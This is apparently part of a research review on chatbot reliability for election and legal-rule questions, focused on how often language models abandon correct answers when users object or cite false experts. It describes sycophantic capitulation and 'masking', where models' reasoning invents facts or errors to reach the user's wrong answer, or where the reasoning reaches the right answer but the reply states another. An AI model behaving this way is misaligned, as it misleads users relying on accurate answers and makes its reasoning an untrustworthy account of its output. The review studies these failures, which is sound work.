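| Bot Mutiny, on the October study | Voting logistics | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9 |
| Schaul and Duncan | The district for a given address | Published October 2026 | Wrong district, among guides that gave one | 22 |

The failure rate can be several times higher under a broader definition of failure. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 900 English answers, with an error rate of 6 percent if outdated and incomplete answers don't count as errors, 12 percent if outdated ones do, and 29 percent if incomplete ones do as well. A Forum AI study, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found that 90 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections failed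 on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but just under 36 percent contained a factual error.

The error rate also depends on which answers are counted. The 22 percent for wrong districts excludes guides that named no district. Of all the guides, about 11 percent named a wrong district, 41 percent named the right one and 48 percent named none. A chatbot could have avoided all errors in this test by never naming a district, but it would not have helped anyone.

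States United's 0 percent also needs careful interpretation. During the second round, Google replaced many of its written summaries of election topics, which had averaged about 225 words, with lists of links. These lists contained nine words of text, so they made almost no claims that could be wrong. None of ChatGPT's claims was false, but 88.9 percent of its replies about candidates for governor left out at least one declared candidate. De la Fuente and colleagues would probably have classed many of those replies as incomplete. States United also changed the questions and the states between rounds, so the fall from 8.2 percent to 0 doesn't measure how much ChatGPT improved.

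States United tested the public versions of ChatGPT and Google, while other studies relied wholly or partly on APIs. Chatbots also change quickly. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handle requests for voter guides after The Washington Post contacted them, so the published results may have been out of date by the time readers saw them.

The same problems affect comparisons over time. In early 2024, according to PBS, participants in a workshop rated more than half of five chatbots' answers about elections as inaccurate. The 13.9 percent error rate from October 2026 is about three quarters lower. Chatbots have very likely improved, but the workshop used different questions and judges, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

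Comparing chatbots within one test is much safer, because they all answer the same questions and the same people mark their answers. In the ten-state review, each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English. The 25-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be due to chance, even though the researchers asked each question only once. The two-point gap between Claude and Grok 4.3 could easily disappear or reverse if they repeated the test. Meta's Muse Spark doesn't belong in the ranking, because the researchers had to question it by hand through its app.

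## How often do models give up right answers, and why?

Most tests of public chatbots scored only the first answer to each question. But users may dispute an answer they doubt, and the chatbot may then abandon a right answer.

In an early study, *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues asked language models questions and then challenged the answers, in the simplest case with just the words of the title. According to Tran's summary, the models changed their answers and became less accurate. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

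Results for newer models vary widely, even for the same model, so the rate at which a model gives up right answers means little without details of how it was challenged. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni added a false claim from a supposed expert to exam questions, and GPT-5 lost only 10 of its 1,201 right answers, or 0.8 percent. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) raised four objections to each answer about medical research, and GPT-5 gave up 88 percent of its right ones.

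### Changes without an objection

A model may change its answer just because it has to answer again. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) controls for this. The researchers put a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it. The user then either objected or only mentioned having looked at the question again that evening. After the neutral remark, an early training version of OLMo 3 7B dropped the verdict with an average probability of 46 percent. The study therefore counts only the extra changes that an objection causes.

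Finished models are steadier. In Tran's test, Qwen2.5-7B lost 12 of its 119 right trivia answers, or 10 percent, when the user wrote only "Again, briefly." But several of the tests below have no such neutral message for comparison, so some of the changed answers may be ordinary inconsistency.

### The length of the dispute

The longer a user argues, the more right answers a model gives up. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SPINE* with 100 questions that each assume something false, such as that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who believes the false premise, never concedes and must bring a new argument each time, up to a limit of 24 objections. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies and counted a collapse only when the tested model stated the false premise as a general truth in its own words.

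The published collapse rates include questions that the model got wrong at first. The table excludes those questions and shows the percentage of right first answers that each model gave up.

| Model | After 4 objections | After 9 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23 | 44 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 61 | 73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46 | 74 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 93 | 97 |

A test that stopped after four objections would have missed almost two thirds of the cases in which GPT-5.6 Terra gave up a right answer. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and still held to its answer at the ninth turn, but gave it up at the twelfth.

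Few people would argue with a chatbot 24 times, so the first column is closer to ordinary use. Even the rates in that column may be too high, because the simulated user argues unusually well. When Tang and colleagues replaced its messages with fixed scripts from an older benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate after four objections fell from 50 to 20 percent.

Longer conversations also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, and a single mistaken verdict of collapse ends the test. If the judge made that mistake on 1 percent of replies, it would wrongly end about a fifth of the conversations that should have lasted all 24 objections. A person who checked 50 of the judge's verdicts on these questions agreed with 43.

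Emotional appeals seemed to weaken the model's position most often. It weakened in 44 percent of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 20 percent for faulty logic and 22 percent for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening. The result is still a concern, because people who ask about eviction or benefits are often under strain.

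The same models gave in less often when the user pressed a stereotype about a group of people. By the end, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed on 20 percent of those questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 21 percent. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't train them in the same way to defend correct facts. That is plausible, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

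### Mild doubt and strong doubt

Kim and colleagues tested how ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic responded to increasingly forceful objections. The user first expressed mild confusion, then repeated a misconception, then gave a personal counterexample, and finally doubted the chatbot's credibility. The model o4-mini wrote the objections and judged whether each answer had changed. The researchers measured resistance, the share of first answers, right or wrong, that a model had not yet abandoned.

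On 897 diagnostic cases, GPT-5 held 93 percent of its answers after the first objection and 83 percent after the fourth. Gemini 3 Pro's share fell from 97 to 81 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped more than half of its answers at the first sign of confusion and held only 16 percent at the end.

This ranking is almost the reverse of SPINE's, where Gemini gave in most often and Claude did fairly well. The versions and subjects differ, but the settings may also have affected the results. Kim and colleagues limited the Claude models to 300 tokens (roughly 200 words) per reply and turned off their extended reasoning, while the other models ran with default settings. A buyer who wants a chatbot that keeps its answers when challenged couldn't rely on either ranking.

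Most models did much worse on 1,000 questions about medical research that allowed only "yes", "no" or "maybe". After four objections, GPT-5 kept 17 percent of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro kept 50 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that with so few possible answers, every objection points directly to a different answer, whereas a model giving an open diagnosis has room to qualify and explain it. Many questions about rules, such as whether a shed needs a permit, have the same yes-or-no form.

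OpenAI's models also gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones on these questions. GPT-5 changed 88 percent of its right answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as misplaced confidence in wrong answers, but they also noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and keep it. "Maybe" is hard to argue against, so if it was usually the wrong answer, that could explain much of the gap.

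### A claim of authority

In PARROT, the false claim comes with the question, before the model has answered. Çelebi and colleagues asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once unchanged and once with an added statement endorsing a particular wrong option, for example from a confident, experienced physician.

Their main measure is the share of questions on which the model chose the expert's option. It was 4 percent for GPT-5, 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80 percent for the much older GPT-4. This overstates the expert's influence on the best models, because it includes questions on which they would have chosen the same wrong option anyway. GPT-5 chose the expert's option 47 times, but in 35 of those cases it had also picked that option without the claim. If we count only the right answers that models gave up, the rates are 0.8 percent for GPT-5, 7 percent for Claude Sonnet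 4.5 and 75 percent for GPT-4. Newer models resist a single false claim far better than GPT-4 did.

PARROT can't show how much of the effect comes from the expert's authority and how much from the suggested answer, because its expert always names one. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by attributing the same kind of suggestion either to the user or to a Stanford professor. When o3-mini had to answer without written reasoning, it dropped right answers 5 percent of the time when the suggestion came from the user and 22 percent when it came from the professor. The rates for GPT-3.5 were 32 and 77 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B dropped right answers about half the time in both cases.

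Those models are old, and authority seemed to matter less in SPINE, which tested newer models that had already given an answer before the user cited anyone. Appeals to credibility weakened the model's position in 26 percent of turns, only slightly more than plain disagreement did.

### A named answer or bare doubt

Tran separated what the user does, such as asking again or saying the answer is wrong, from any answer the user's message contains. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B responded to 200 trivia questions, 119 of which it had answered correctly.

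| The user's second message | Right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 10 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 60 | 15 |
| Says it is wrong and names a wrong answer | 25 | 0 |
| Just states a wrong answer | 65 | 1 |
| Says it is wrong and names the right answer | 13 | 80 |
| Just states the right answer | 8 | 70 |

Tran concludes that the effect of a challenge comes almost entirely from the answer it states. The table supports this for corrections. Models corrected 70 percent of errors when given the right answer without an accusation, and 15 percent when given only the accusation. The pattern was the same with everyday wording, where "I think it's" followed by the right answer worked well and "I think you might be off" did little.

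The conclusion fits the loss of right answers less well. The model gave up 60 percent of its right answers when told only that they were wrong. It gave up slightly more when the challenge stated a wrong answer, but less than half as many when an accusation included one. Doubt alone seems to make the model drop an answer without giving it a better one, while a specific wrong answer may at least give it something to compare with what it knows.

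Models also vary a good deal in how often they give up right answers. When the user disputed an answer and suggested a wrong one, Llama-3-8B gave up 56 right answers on a set of 200 trivia questions, while Phi-4 gave up 8.

Asking a model "Are you sure?" does less harm than telling it that it is wrong. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, depending on the model. When the user asserted something false instead, the models reversed 13 to 27.5 percent of their right answers, and the reasoning model o3 reversed 18 percent. "Are you sure?" probably did so much less damage than the flat denial in Tran's test because it doesn't claim that the answer is wrong.

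### Room to reason

A bare challenge can also help if the model has room to work through the question again. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions. The user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model could reply freely up to a fixed length before giving its final choice.

Limited to 96 tokens, about 70 words, Qwen3-4B gave up 8 percent of its right answers when challenged and corrected 12 percent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it gave up 14 percent and corrected 43 percent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the longer limit raised corrections from 22 to 43 percent and left the share of right answers it gave up at about 13 percent.

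So longer replies helped the models correct mistakes but didn't help them keep right answers. Even when Qwen3-4B had given a right answer a probability of at least 90 percent, it abandoned that answer 11 percent of the time.

Cutting a reply off partway may be worse than having the model write a short one. Qwen3-4B gave up 39 percent of its right answers in replies cut off at 1,024 tokens, compared with 12 percent in replies it finished. The unfinished replies were probably to harder questions, so the cut-off may not be the whole cause. The result is still a reason for caution about the Claude scores in the medical study, which limited replies to 300 tokens.

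These findings seem to contradict Tran's, in which a bare challenge corrected only 15 percent of errors. The format probably explains most of the difference. Tran asked for brief answers to open questions and doesn't rule out that step-by-step reconsideration can repair errors. Lee's questions had four options, so a model that drops a wrong option and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. Chance could account for Qwen3-4B's correction rate of 12 percent in short replies, but chance alone can't produce a rate of 43 percent.

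The format doesn't fully explain the difference, because even with short replies, Lee's models gave up a far smaller share of their right answers than Qwen2.5-7B, which gave up 60 percent. The two studies also used different models, questions and wording for the challenge, and neither can show which of these mattered.

Which result applies to rules depends on the question. Someone asking whether a shed needs a permit may have given its height and location. A model that has learned the permit conditions can check the shed against them again, so this case is closer to Lee's test. The permit fee is more like a trivia answer, which the model either has memorized or hasn't.

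Correcting more wrong answers also doesn't help much if the chatbot is usually right, because it has few to correct. Suppose a chatbot gave 100 answers, 90 of them right, and users challenged them all. At Qwen3-8B's rates with long replies, it would give up about 11 right answers and correct about 4 wrong ones, leaving 83 right.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This generally makes them harder to talk out of a right answer, but the answer can change even when the reasoning doesn't. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), the user challenged each answer eight times, in ways that included expressing doubt, appealing to experts and suggesting wrong answers. Qwen3-32B abandoned a right answer on 12 percent of general-knowledge questions with reasoning switched on, compared with 30 percent with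 it off.

When the model gave up a right answer with reasoning on, its reasoning still reached that answer about half the time. In one case the user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found. The model worked through the options again and concluded that C was right, then answered D. A second model judge, GPT-4o, read 100 cases of this kind and found the same right conclusion in 86 and no clear conclusion in 13.

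Li and colleagues also looked at which letter the model was most likely to produce immediately after its reasoning. In 84 percent of these cases it was the right one, so the model still had the right answer at that point, and something in writing the final reply overrode it. The problem was worst when the user had named a wrong letter.

Tang and colleagues found something similar in larger models. When a model gave in to a false premise, its reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83 percent of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. The correct fact also appeared earlier in these conversations, so some of the reasoning may only have repeated it.

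In other cases, the reasoning itself shifts towards the user's view. Feng and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six models from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning usually reduced agreement with the user. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave up right answers for a user's suggestion 38 percent of the time when answering directly and 8 percent when reasoning. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 8 percent when answering directly to 17 percent when reasoning.

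When the reasoning did lead to the suggested answer, it often contained contradictions, arithmetic errors or made-up facts that supported that answer. Feng and colleagues call this masking, because the text looks like a genuine argument. The biased reasoning hardly differed from unbiased reasoning in length, vocabulary, sentence structure or tone. For example, a chatbot might miscount the days to a deadline and arrive at the date the user had proposed, and the user would have to redo the count to notice the error.

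### The rates side by side

The table brings together one result from each of six studies. Kim and colleagues' questions are the ones about medical research.

| Study | Model | Questions | Pushback | Right answers given up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çelebi and colleagues | GPT-5 | Exam questions in 13 subjects | False expert claim, added to the question | 0.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | General knowledge | Eight varied challenges | 12 |
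| Lee | Qwen3-8B, long replies | Exam questions | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | 13 |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | Questions with a false premise | Four adaptive objections | 23 |
| Tran | Qwen2.5-7B | Trivia | A bare statement that the answer is wrong | 60 |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5 | Yes, no or maybe | Four objections of increasing force | 88 |

The order is little help in judging which model is most reliable, because GPT-5 is both first and last. The two tests of GPT-5 differ in several ways. In one, a single false claim appears before the model has answered, and in the other the user keeps objecting to an answer that was partly a matter of judgement.

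### Remedies and their side effects

The easiest remedy to try is telling the model not to change its answer without a reason. Lee did this with Qwen3-4B, but it made no measurable difference. The capitulation rate in short replies went from 7.9 to 7.3 percent. A larger model may follow such an instruction better.

Lee also tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it replies. At one setting, steering stopped Qwen3-4B from giving up any right answers. But it also cut the model's corrections of wrong answers from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, so accuracy didn't change.

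In short replies, correcting a wrong answer and giving up a right one seem to come from the same general tendency to change the answer. Lee trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state, which wrong answers the model would correct. When replies were cut short, the classifier could also help predict which right answers the model would give up, but with full replies it added nothing. This suggests that, if the model has room to reason, a remedy could make it give up fewer right answers without also making it correct fewer wrong ones. However, Lee tested steering almost entirely without giving the model room to reason.

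Steering would be more useful if it applied only to right answers. Lee tried this with a program that estimated whether each first answer was right, but accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B. A program whose estimates were always correct would have raised it by 6.9 points. The gain was small because the model is poor at detecting its own mistakes, which also makes it hard to train models to abstain at the right time.

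Another idea is to rewrite the final answer to match the reasoning, since the reasoning often stays right. Li and colleagues tried this and made things worse. On the general-knowledge questions, 56 percent of the rewrites did harm and 13 percent corrected an error, and overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points. By then, the reasoning also contained the user's wrong option, and the rewritten answer often used that option instead.

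In Tran's test, a retrieved sentence containing the right answer repaired most persistent errors, but a sentence on the subject that lacked the answer led four models to abandon between 22 and 70 percent of the answers they had got right twice. A chatbot that searches the web when challenged could therefore give up a right answer after finding a page that is on topic but doesn't contain the answer. Tran suggests checking that a passage contains an answer before using it as a correction. On trivia questions, this check prevented much of the damage when it used the known right answer, which a chatbot doesn't have. A version that relied on the model's own answer repaired at most 12 percent of errors.

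The training that turns a model into an assistant can make it both more accurate and firmer. Çelebi and colleagues compared two small Qwen3.5 models before and after this training. Afterwards, the larger one followed false expert claims 27 percentage points less often and answered more questions correctly. This is compatible with the finding that preference training made OLMo 3 give in more, because preference training is only one part of the process. Training aimed directly at firmness is riskier. Ma and colleagues found that it made small models ignore good evidence.

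Kim and colleagues propose training models to acknowledge a concern and then maintain their position, a pattern they call "Yes, but". Gemini's replies tended to follow this pattern, while Claude's tended to agree and then build on the objection. The researchers observed this difference but did not test whether teaching the pattern would help. A polite concession doesn't always lead a model to give up its answer. In Lee's test, OLMo-2 7B began about 80 percent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but gave up only about 20 percent of its right answers.

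### Disputes about rules

None of these studies set out to test rules that change over time or differ by place. PARROT comes closest because it reports results for law separately. GPT-5 chose the false expert's option on 8 of 100 professional law questions, compared with 3.6 percent of questions overall, and GPT-4.1 did so on 13, compared with 10 percent overall. PARROT suggests that the models give special weight to an experienced attorney's word. With so few questions, the difference could be chance, and the models may also have known less law to begin with. These are multiple-choice exam questions, so the results don't show how models respond when someone disputes a current rule, such as this year's filing deadline.

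Models probably give up right answers about obscure local rules more often than in these tests. GPT-5 never followed the false expert in elementary mathematics, where it can work out the answer, but did so on 9 percent of questions about obscure general facts, more than in any other subject. Lee also found that a model's confidence in its first answer predicted well whether it would keep that answer. A model whose training data included a town's permit fee on only one web page has little basis for confidence, even when it gives the fee correctly.

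When a rule is outdated, a model may instead hold on to a wrong answer. If it learned the old German requirement of a signed letter from many pages, it may stick to it firmly even when a tenant truthfully replies that the law has changed. The studies in this section can't measure that kind of error because no user in them reports a change made after the model's cutoff. A model that rejected all such reports could still score very well. Where the user is right, as in some of Tran's conversations, the question is ordinary trivia and the answer could have been in the training data.

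Results from mathematics are a particularly poor guide here, since no amount of reasoning will reveal that a parliament amended a section last month.

It's less clear whether having the official text would protect a right answer. In the medical study, each research question came with the abstract it was about, and GPT-5 still gave up 88 percent of its right answers. Yet leading models in *Reclaim Evaluation* usually resisted pressure when they had the original source. The results may differ because it's often debatable whether an abstract supports a claim, whereas a statute that sets a two-month deadline leaves no room for debate. If so, retrieving the official text should protect answers about exact figures and dates better than answers that require interpretation, such as whether a tenant's hardship is severe enough.

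The tenant's two emails would make a suitable test. If half the cases came from 2024 and half from 2025, a model that always gave in and a model that never gave in would each be right only half the time.
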